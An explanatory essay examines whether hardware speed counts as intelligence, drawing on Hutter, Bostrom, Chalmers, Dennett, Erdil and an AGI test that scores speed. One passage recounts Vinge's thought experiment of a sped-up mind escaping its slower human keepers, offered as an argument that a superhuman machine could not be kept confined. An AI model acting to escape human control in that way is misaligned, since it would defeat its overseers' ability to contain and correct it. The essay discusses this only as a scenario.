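# Whether raw computational speed is a meaningful component of machine intelligence

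## What speed, quantity of computation and algorithmic quality mean

One machine can outperform another because its hardware runs faster, because it does more computation on the problem, or because it uses a better algorithm. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether raw speed is part of intelligence or merely something intelligence can use. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), an essay on whether machine intelligence could grow without limit, puts the question in its simplest form. If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs but one is quicker, it asks, "is the faster one more intelligent?"

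AI companies now sell something almost exactly like this. Anthropic's customers can pay extra for *Fast mode*, in which the same Claude model writes up to 2.5 times as much text per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same multiple. Anthropic says in its documentation that its version involves "no change to intelligence or capabilities", which amounts to answering "no" to Hutter's question. Whether that answer is right depends partly on what "faster" means, and people use the word in several senses.

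### Definitions

Speed, in the strict sense, is how fast a system carries out serial steps, which must follow one another. Long division is serial because nobody can work out the third digit before the second. Adding up a thousand shopping bills can be done in parallel, meaning at the same time, by a thousand clerks who take one bill each. Hiring more clerks gets the bills done sooner, but only a faster clerk can shorten the division.

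Quantity of computation, or compute, is the total number of operations a system performs, however long they take. One processor running for an hour performs as many operations as sixty identical processors running for a minute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to design an intelligence test for any kind of agent, using a measure of complexity that includes a program's running time. They count that time in steps rather than seconds, because otherwise a puzzle's complexity would depend on the speed of the computer.

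Speed and quantity of computation differ even at the limits of physics. A given amount of energy allows only so many operations per second, and Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* shows that this limit is the same for serial and parallel machines. Dividing the energy among ten times as many logic gates makes each gate run ten times slower. The total number of operations per second doesn't change, but any single chain of steps takes ten times as long.

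The usual unit of quantity is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data equates with one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, and differs from FLOP as litres per second differ from litres. People often confuse the two. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, expands FLOP in a footnote as operations "per second" but elsewhere uses it for totals. Comments under a forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs", use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead*, criticise a comparison that gave figures in "flops" for both the human brain and GPT-3, a text-writing system from 2020. The brain's figure, roughly 10¹⁵, is a rate, while GPT-3's, roughly 10²³, is the total number of operations used to train it. Dividing the total by the rate gives a length of time, not a ratio of speeds. Something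 working at the brain's estimated rate would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training did.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives two ways to estimate the total number of operations used in training. One counts the operations that the system's design and data require. The other multiplies the hardware's rate of computation by how long it ran. A chip's advertised rate is a peak under ideal conditions, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) warns that real workloads achieve much less, so using the advertised rate unadjusted would overestimate the total.

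Users also notice a system's latency, the time from a question or event to the response, and its throughput, the amount of work it finishes per unit of time, including work done in parallel. Adding a second identical server doubles the number of questions a company can answer in an hour but does not shorten each customer's wait. Latency includes the wait for the first word and the time taken to produce the rest of the text. The fast mode mainly speeds up the text once it has started and has little effect on the wait for the first word. Anthropic advises customers to switch it off when cost matters more than latency.

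Algorithmic quality is how well a method turns computation into correct answers. Where possible, researchers measure it by the computation needed for a given result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define a new method's compute-equivalent gain as f(C), where the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C). The gain may change with C, which matters a good deal for language models.

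Algorithms have improved much more for some problems than for others. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises a survey by Sherry and Thompson of 113 standard computing problems. The running times of the best algorithms had improved dramatically for 14% of the problems. For 30–43%, the improvement at least matched Moore's law, the long-run doubling of what chips can do. For about half, running times had hardly improved.

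The measurement is less reliable for AI systems, because no two differ only in method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared models directly and got reductions in training compute of anywhere from 2 to 400 times per year, but they regard this way of measuring as quite unreliable. They point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. It would be careless to infer from this that methods improve fivefold every month, or 5¹² times a year.

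### A worked example

Suppose method A needs 10¹⁵ operations to solve a problem and method B needs 10¹³. On a machine that does 10¹² operations a second, A takes 1,000 seconds and B takes 10. On a machine 100 times faster, A also takes 10 seconds. An observer who sees only the answer and the running time cannot tell B on the slower machine from A on the faster one, although A uses 100 times as many operations. If the observer doesn't know the running times, all three runs look the same, because they produce the same answer.

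In the example, a longer wait can substitute for speed, and faster hardware for a better method, but each substitution fails in a common situation.

Under a deadline, running longer can no longer make up for a slow method. If the problem must be solved within one minute, A fails on the ordinary machine and B succeeds. Faster hardware lets A finish in time but makes no difference to B's success, since B already met the limit. Better hardware and a better method each cut the running time by a factor of 100, and together by 10,000, but either one is enough to meet the deadline, so adding the other does not help meet it.

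A deadline can also change which method is best. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proves for a simple class of machines that, when the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Three procedures in the paper's illustration have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. An agent with six seconds should use the procedure worth 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the procedure worth 0.7 takes only 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice, even though the procedures themselves haven't changed.

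Serial steps limit how far extra hardware can substitute for a better method. "A hundred times faster" often means a hundred processors, which help only with work that can run in parallel. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued decades ago, as *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) recounts, that most parallel programs contain some portion that a single processor must execute alone. Suppose a tenth of method A's operations are serial. On 100 processors, A then takes 109 seconds, with 100 for the serial tenth and 9 for the rest. A million processors would still need 100 seconds, but a single processor that runs every step 100 times faster needs only 10. The 100-processor machine and the single fast processor have the same rating, 10¹⁴ operations a second, but the single processor finishes this task almost eleven times faster.

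### Two tests

A factor counts as a meaningful component of a machine's intelligence if changing it alone changes what the system can achieve. Faster hardware changes only speed if the system performs the same operations and reaches the same answer sooner. If the system uses the saved time to perform more operations, the quantity of computation changes too, and any improvement in the answer may be due to the extra operations rather than the speed.

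Two factors are separable if their gains multiply without interacting, so that the gain from improving one does not depend on the level of the other. For the training of AI systems, researchers express this through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the method relative to some chosen baseline. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(compute) + log(efficiency)

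If training method B needs 1/100 as many operations as method A for the same result, then 10¹⁵ operations with B are worth 10¹⁷ with A. In powers of ten, 17 = 15 + 2, where 15 is the quantity of computation and 2 is the gain in algorithmic quality. The two are separable only if the 2 stays the same whether the developer uses 10¹⁵ operations or 10²⁵.

*GATE*, by Erdil and colleagues, does not distinguish between serial and parallel work, an omission they acknowledge. It defines hardware efficiency H in operations per year per dollar and software efficiency S in effective operations per actual operation, so a unit of effective compute per year costs 1/(H × S). The equation has no separate term for speed in the strict sense, so a thousand slow chips count the same as one chip a thousand times as fast if the total price is the same.

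### Language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, programs that take in a text and predict how it continues. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next, so writing is a serial process. The model computes each prediction by doing arithmetic on the text and on its parameters, which are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers.

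In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts these parameters so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text. Most of the model's knowledge of history or chemistry comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and only those 37 billion count in the estimate. Developers can therefore add parameters to a model of this kind without increasing the computation in proportion.

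Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to train the model. Test-time compute is the computation the finished model uses for each answer, and a model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. The fast modes produce tokens more quickly but don't change either quantity.

### Three views

There are roughly three positions on where speed belongs:

1. The component view: speed is one part of intelligence among several.
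2. The resource view: speed is only a resource, and intelligence lies in the method.
3. The entanglement view: speed, quantity of computation and method cannot be cleanly separated.

The view that speed is a component of intelligence has a long history in definitions of the term. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, "including time", to achieve goals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives speed a tenth of the marks in its test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. One argument for the view is that ignoring time makes intelligence look too easy to build. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a program that blindly tried every possibility could then qualify as intelligent.

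Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, regard processing speed as at least partly cognitive, since how fast someone solves a problem depends on strategy and on finding the relevant knowledge. But speed also depends on hardware and the network connection, so they leave it off their list of ten mental faculties and recommend measuring it alongside all of them. Speed matters in practice because a self-driving car that recognises a hazard correctly but too late cannot avoid it.

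Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend the resource view. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them and the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. Similarly, a rat with human abilities would not be cleverer than a human just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency a key goal of AI research, but distinct from intelligence.

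Some definitions of intelligence count efficiency rather than raw speed. Lawrence, in *Living Together* (2017), suggests that if two agents have the same goal and information, the one that reaches the goal with fewer resources, such as energy, could be judged more intelligent. By that definition, method B ranks above method A even though their answers are identical. A faster chip makes no difference unless it also saves energy.

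One thought experiment challenges the idea of judging intelligence by outputs alone. A table that listed a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses that the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the table seems unintelligent, its size may be the reason, in which case resources do bear on intelligence. Slowness can hardly be the reason, because looking up an entry takes almost no calculation. The example is therefore a reason to consider resources when judging intelligence, but it gives little support for considering speed in particular.

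Those who hold the entanglement view doubt that the factors can be separated. Psychologists have a reason to try, because a dull person will fail many hard problems even with unlimited time, which suggests that speed and ability are different things. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this is probably true but call the independence of time and intelligence "quite an assumption". Systems that quickly produce a reasonable action and improve it if given more time seem more adaptable than systems that produce nothing until late. Russell and Subramanian treat an agent as a program together with the machine that runs it. A chess program that is certain to choose the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long does not play well in a tournament.

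The views lead to different predictions about knowledge tasks, where success depends mainly on having and retrieving the right information. An example is a quiz question about the date of a treaty, with no time limit. If speed is a component of intelligence in the way that memory is, a faster system should get somewhat more of these questions right. Under a milder version of the component view, the faster system would get no more questions right, but its quicker replies would count as an achievement in themselves.

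On the resource view, running the same model on hardware ten times faster should not change its score, because a model that never learned a date will fail to produce it at any speed. Only a better method or better information should raise the score.

On the entanglement view, the result should depend on how the system uses the time it saves. A system that only recalls should gain nothing, while one that can search documents or check one recollection against another should gain an amount that varies with the method.

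A defender of the resource view can accept that last prediction and attribute the gain to extra operations rather than speed. To tell the views apart, an experimenter would have to vary the speed while holding the number of operations fixed, then vary the number of operations under at least two methods to see whether the gains match.

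## The speeded-up mind: thought experiments on whether faster is smarter

Long before anyone could vary the speed of a thinking machine, writers imagined changing only the speed of a mind and asked what it could then do. The answer depends a great deal on which mind they started with.

### A prisoner and a dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined speeding up a human mind and a dog's mind. He used the human case to argue that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master spends one minute on a reply, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next message. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out within a few years of subjective time, even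 while thinking only ordinary human thoughts. He called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity".

Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. What he called strong superhumanity takes more than a faster clock.

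In both stories, speeding up a mind gives more of whatever it already produces. A human could probably plan an escape given enough years, so the speed-up helps. If no sequence of dog thoughts ends in a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, speeding up the dog's thinking doesn't help. The dog example relies on intuition and has not been tested, but it suggests a useful question about any speed-up, namely whether the original mind would eventually have reached the same result.

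The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a classification on this contrast in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better.

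Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, though it would find the rest of the world frustratingly slow. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel to such a mind like more than eighteen hours.

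His example of a collective superintelligence is a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares the two routes on the task of quickly finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed should find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. The notes conclude from this that a fast individual can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well.

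That seems too strong for knowledge tasks. The notes concede that a group often has more varied knowledge, but argue that one fast mind could try varied approaches at different times. Trying another approach doesn't give the mind facts it never learned. If nobody may look anything up, ten people with different educations will beat one person who thinks ten times as fast.

Bostrom argues that intelligence also depends on quality, and points to whales and elephants, whose brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. These cases are good evidence that a brain's organisation matters as well as its amount of computation. They are weaker evidence about speed, since nobody has tested what a whale's brain could do if it ran much faster. Hutter addresses speed more directly,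 remarking that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

### Doing the calculation by hand

There is an argument that differences in the quality of thinking are really differences in speed. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. Anyone with enough paper, time and patience can follow the rules by hand. So if thinking is a kind of computation, an ordinary person could in principle carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking, but much more slowly.

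*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to an internet mailing list, extended the argument by imagining twenty poodles trained to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. The dogs receive input as coloured lights and give output by pushing with a paw. Software copies of their brains then run on a huge computer, where the virtual dogs move along a virtual tape and follow its instructions. Because dogs get bored and make mistakes, the majority's answer counts as the output, and any dissenter gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape is either a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius.

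The genius here comes from the program on the tape. If electrical switches replaced the poodles, the system would produce the same output, but if a payroll program replaced the original one, it would produce only payslips. Vinge's dog could use only a dog's own methods, whereas the poodles serve as hardware for somebody else's. Yudkowsky (1997) replied on the same list that a speeded-up brain counts as superintelligent if intelligence means operations per second, but not if it means "smartness" in the sense used in an earlier Yudkowsky essay.

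The phrase "much more slowly" also gives little sense of how large the difference is. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimates that a leading language model of the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. At the lower figure, a clerk doing one operation every ten seconds, day and night, would take over 30,000 years to produce a single token. A clerk working a million times faster would still need about twelve days.

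The clerk also needs someone to supply the program. A person who wants a proof may have unlimited paper and still not know which rules to follow. Trying every possible program in turn might eventually find the right one, but this is the blind search that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were reluctant to call intelligent. The argument from Turing machines covers only the ability to follow a good method, not the ability to find one.

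For knowledge tasks the argument fails even with unlimited time, unless the missing fact, or some evidence of it, is already on the tape.

### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

A mind exchanges information with its surroundings, and the surroundings have a speed too. Hutter therefore asks what happens when an agent (anything that observes and acts) and its environment each run faster.

Suppose the agent takes 100 steps of thought a second and receives one observation a second from the environment. A tenfold change then gives the following figures.

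| Change | Steps of thought per second | Observations per second | Steps of thought per observation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Both ten times faster | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the environment ten times faster | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the agent ten times faster | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Only the environment ten times slower | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

If an agent and its environment speed up together, the agent has as much time to think about each observation as before, so it does the same things in the same order. Hutter argues that without an outside clock, there is no net effect. People in a computer simulation could not tell that someone had sped up the entire simulation. If they could see the outside world, the people there would appear to slow down, but they would not seem less intelligent.

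If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action it takes, as if slow colleagues had started answering promptly. Its decisions become better informed, provided it has enough computation left to process the information. If it had instant access to all information, its own capacity to search and process that information would become the limit. This kind of speed-up should help most with knowledge tasks, even though the agent itself is no faster.

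If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but, from its perspective, new information arrives very slowly. Hutter expects better decisions here too. He suspects there is some limit to what thinking can extract from limited information, though he finds this much less clear. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers the same situation using a device from a Japanese cartoon that gives its user extra time. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for the device, because human users would suffer severe drawbacks and extra thinking cannot shorten some steps in science. It argues that an emulated brain would avoid most of these problems and could use its speed much better.

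The last two rows of the table show why the choice of clock matters. In both, the agent performs 1,000 steps of thought per observation, and the two cases are the same from the inside. By a wall clock, the agent makes decisions at the original rate in one case and at a tenth of that rate in the other. Speeding up the agent makes its decisions more intelligent when measured in the environment's time. In the agent's own time, the same change looks like a slower world, with decisions that are better reasoned but less well informed.

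Vinge's thought experiment about a sped-up dog is similarly ambiguous about whether the dog's surroundings speed up too. A thousand years of "doggy living" seems to require a yard, other dogs and thrown sticks that all run at the dog's pace, in which case only a clock outside that world would show a difference. If only the dog were sped up, it would experience weeks of waiting between throws.

Hutter then argues that whether extra computation improves decisions depends on the program. Some search methods keep improving as they run, and in simple settings they can reach the best possible answer. In more realistic settings, usually ones that involve learning, many methods level off before the optimum. A program that already plays perfect noughts and crosses would gain only quicker moves. At the other extreme is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that would make the best decision in any situation if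 it had infinite computation. Because faster hardware can improve decisions greatly or not at all, Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

The boundary between speed and intelligence is clearer if we distinguish the speed of computation from its quantity. Hutter uses "speed explosion" for any rapid growth in computational resources, which covers both. If the faster agent in the table stopped after its usual 100 steps and waited, it would make the same decisions as before, so any improvement comes from the other 900 steps. The difficulty is therefore in separating intelligence from the quantity of computation, and speed matters because it determines how much computation the agent can do before the next event.

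### Two explosions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers assumes an answer to whether faster is smarter rather than arguing for one. He examines the intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than itself, and so on. In a speed explosion, by contrast, machines design faster processors, which speed up the designers and so shorten the next round of design.

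Suppose that each generation needs two years of its own working time to design a successor twice as fast. In calendar time, the first design takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. The total approaches four years but never passes it. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

Chalmers regards the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, though they work well together. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations then multiply intelligence by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the first generation takes two years, all ten take slightly less than four years, compared with twenty if speed never changed. The machines end up equally intelligent either way, so in this example speed affects only how soon they reach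 that level.

This result follows from the assumption that a speed-up "with no other relevant changes" is not an increase in intelligence. Chalmers does not argue for this assumption, and it fits a little poorly with his proposal to judge intelligence wholly by behaviour, since shouting a warning after a crash is different behaviour from shouting it before. To keep both, he would have to judge behaviour by which outputs a system produces and ignore when it produces them.

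### The table with all the answers

Judging intelligence only by outputs raises the problem of the giant table of replies that Aaronson discusses. The philosopher Ned Block described the original version in 1981, a machine that stores whole conversations, and thought it obviously unintelligent because it only looks things up. Chalmers groups Block with John Searle, another philosopher who denied that matching human behaviour is enough for having a mind. Searle's best-known example is a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules.

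Daniel Dennett's essay *Fast Thinking* replies, mainly to Searle, that a mind has to work out what matters in a changing world soon enough to act on it, and that a system too slow to do so is not intelligent in any practical sense, however elaborate it is. This argument has some force against the person with the rule book, who would need 30,000 years to produce the first token if the rules were anything like a language model.

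A time limit also constrains Block's table, even though the table needs so little calculation, because its entries take up space and a signal needs time to reach them. Suppose, generously, that a solid ball holds one complete conversation in each atom, and that a signal must reach the right atom and return within a second. The speed of light then limits the ball's radius to 150,000 kilometres, which leaves room for roughly 10⁵⁴ atoms. If sensible text allows two choices on average for each new character, 10⁵⁴ entries cover conversations of about 180 characters, or a couple of sentences. Allowing two seconds instead of one gives the ball eight times the volume but adds only three characters.

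So no physical table could keep up a conversation, and Dennett's requirement excludes it. Block can answer that the example was never about engineering. In a world where signals travel instantly, the table would reply at once but seem no more intelligent, so it must lack something other than speed.

Promptness doesn't seem strictly necessary either. An emulation of a brilliant physicist running at a thousandth of normal speed could not hold a normal conversation or drive safely, but given a thousand times as long, it would write the same papers. If its surroundings slowed by the same factor, its behaviour would show no sign of the change, as in Hutter's first case. Dennett's requirement is a threshold that depends on the mind's surroundings. Once an answer arrives in time, arriving earlier adds nothing, so the requirement gives little support to a scale on which faster always means more intelligent.

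Looking things up is a sensible way to do knowledge tasks. Unlike a table of conversations, a table of treaty dates grows only with the number of treaties. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, suggests that a system might be superintelligent because it has a very large memory with efficient indexing and retrieval. Wilks doubts that speed has much to do with intelligence, since enough parallel hardware can always provide more speed. This argument is wrong about serial work but fair about retrieval, because many processors can search different parts of memory at once.

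### How fast could a machine think?

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. This doesn't necessarily mean that a machine with human abilities would think ten million times faster. A comment under Erdil's post recalls Yudkowsky using a comparison of this kind in a 2010 debate.

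Erdil objects that a clock cycle is not a unit of thought. Erdil's example is the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that ran many language models at the time, with a clock rate of 1.41 billion cycles a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. Language models work mainly by multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and even the smallest such multiplication takes around 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles, per token, which works out to 50 tokens a second.

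So far the argument is convincing. Erdil then compares total computation and finds that the brain's estimated rate would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that these models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and prefers to compare quantities of computation.

This applies a serial limit to the machine but not to the brain. Bostrom estimates that the brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential operations per second. If one round of neural firing counts as one multiplication, a brain would need about two seconds to do the 200 successive multiplications for one token, however many neurons it had. The GPU takes a fiftieth of a second. By this rough comparison, the machine is about a hundred times faster, far less than ten million times.

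Some commenters reached a similar figure in other ways. One noted that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil replied that this ignores quality. A system can produce random tokens extremely fast, and a calculator is quicker than GPT-4 without being a better thinker. GPT-4 took longer over each token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil would still call it the faster thinker on a hard problem. Another commenter suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both systems can do, and estimated that language models are 10 to 100 times faster than people on those. That seems the most sensible rule, because we can't measure a system's speed on a problem it never solves.

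In another reply, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own circuit, instead of sharing a few circuits among them. This might run about a million times faster than a brain, but for a model of GPT-3's size it would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a more recent GPU. Erdil answered that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain would be over a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer replied that designers would use thousands of small chips with optical links, and that nobody will build such a machine soon because slower, shared hardware earns more money. Several commenters added that physical experiments would delay research in any case.

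There doesn't seem to be a fundamental law that fixes thinking at human speed, and nobody in the exchange appealed to one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, bases its argument about what is physically possible on the speed of transistors in circuits hard-wired to compute which neurons fire next. Quantum mechanics sets a much higher speed limit. Sandberg (2018) gives πħ/2E as the minimum time a system with mean energy E needs to move to a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one joule, that is about 10⁻³⁴ seconds.

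Language models have already run faster than Erdil estimated. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a test in which specialised Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second, thirty times the rate in Erdil's estimate. That estimate was evidently a limit on GPUs rather than on language models. The fast modes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell offer a modest speedup by comparison.

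Gwern thinks much greater speedups are possible, and would not be surprised if a programming task that took 1.5 seconds in the test eventually took about 10 milliseconds. Some of the proposals would make each step faster, such as higher clock rates with aggressive cooling, chips with the model's parameters built into the circuits, and computing with light. Many of the others would reduce the amount of computation, through programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter chains of reasoning, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Merging several layers into one wide layer would shorten the chain of serial steps without necessarily reducing the number of operations. An unknown share of the 150-fold gain that Gwern imagines would therefore come from better methods.

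Gwern describes the result as "super-fast" rather than "super-smart" intelligence, but also suggests a way to convert the first into the second. Ten copies of a fast model running in parallel, with another model picking the best answer, might match a slower model ten times the size. This uses ten times as much computation, and it works only if at least one copy finds a good answer and the other model can recognise it.

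## An intelligence test for AI that gives speed a tenth of the marks

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, proposes a test that gives speed 10 points out of 100. They informally define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and a score of 100% represents that level.

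The test's list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which psychologists built from over a century of results on human mental tests. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. CHC has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. The top layer is a single general factor, called g, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme to some degree.

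Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
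| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, and none of the 30 extra points came from Speed.

### Why both models got three points

The Speed domain covers ten narrow abilities, each worth one point. A machine earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned points for the same abilities.

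| Ability | Example of a task | Points for each model |
|---|---|---:|
| Perceptual search | Find a bell in a crowded picture | 0 |
| Perceptual comparison | Spot the names that differ between two lists | 0 |
| Reading speed | Start answering a prompt of 100,000 tokens | 1 |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1 |
| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | 1 |
| Simple reaction time | Say "beep" whenever a speaker says the letter Q | 0 |
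| Choice reaction time | Report whether an arrow points left or right | 0 |
| Inspection time | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0 |
| Comparison speed | Choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 0 |
| Pointer fluency | Draw circles with a virtual mouse for 30 seconds | 0 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both read, write and do simple sums quickly. Several of the other tests involve pictures, sound or a mouse, which GPT-4 could not handle and GPT-5 handled slowly. GPT-5 also often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

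The two models score the same three points for different reasons, so faster hardware would affect them differently. If GPT-5 ran fast enough to pass all ten tests, its total would rise from 57 to 64 without it learning anything new. GPT-4, like Vinge's dog faced with geometry, would still fail the picture and sound tests at any speed.

The unchanged score also doesn't show that the models were equally fast, because each point is pass or fail. A model that writes a thousand times faster than a person gets the same one point for writing as a model that only just keeps up. The fast modes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell would add no points. The domain treats speed much as Dennett does, as a threshold that a mind has to reach. But its threshold is the pace of an educated adult, which has no particular connection with how soon anyone needs the answer.

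The ten tests also measure different kinds of speed. A language model writes one token at a time but can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so extra chips can shorten the wait before it starts answering. The reading test therefore partly measures how much hardware the company has assigned to the model.

Speed also affects scores in other domains. Six points for memory retrieval depend on fluency, such as how many uses for a pencil the system can list in 60 seconds. One point for auditory processing requires conversation without long delays, and one for visual processing covers the speed and accuracy of scanning a scene. These bring the total that depends at least partly on speed to as many as 18 points.

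The retrieval domain scores fluency and accuracy separately. To get the four points for accuracy, a model must give wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, without searching the internet. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got four of the six points for fluency and none for accuracy. They recalled a great deal quickly but often made things up, so fast recall doesn't guarantee correct recall. The one-point gain in General Knowledge came from the culture category, which includes current affairs and recognising a person in a picture. Better information and the ability to see are more likely explanations for that gain than speed.

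The published scores stop at GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares some newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses a different set of 17 benchmarks, so its results don't extend the series.

### Are quick people cleverer?

Speed is on the list because of research on people. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton tried to measure mental ability through reaction times and the ability to tell sounds apart. Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test was the first modern intelligence test, thought relatively complex tasks would work better, and scores on his test predicted how well children did at school.

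Galton was partly right, however. In *Reaction times and intelligence differences* (2001), Deary, Der and Ford tested 900 Scots aged about 56. The correlation between intelligence scores and reaction time was −0.31 when participants pressed a single button at a signal, and −0.49 when they chose among four buttons. A correlation of −1 would mean reaction time predicted scores perfectly, with the fastest people scoring highest, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring −0.49 gives 0.24, so choice reaction time accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

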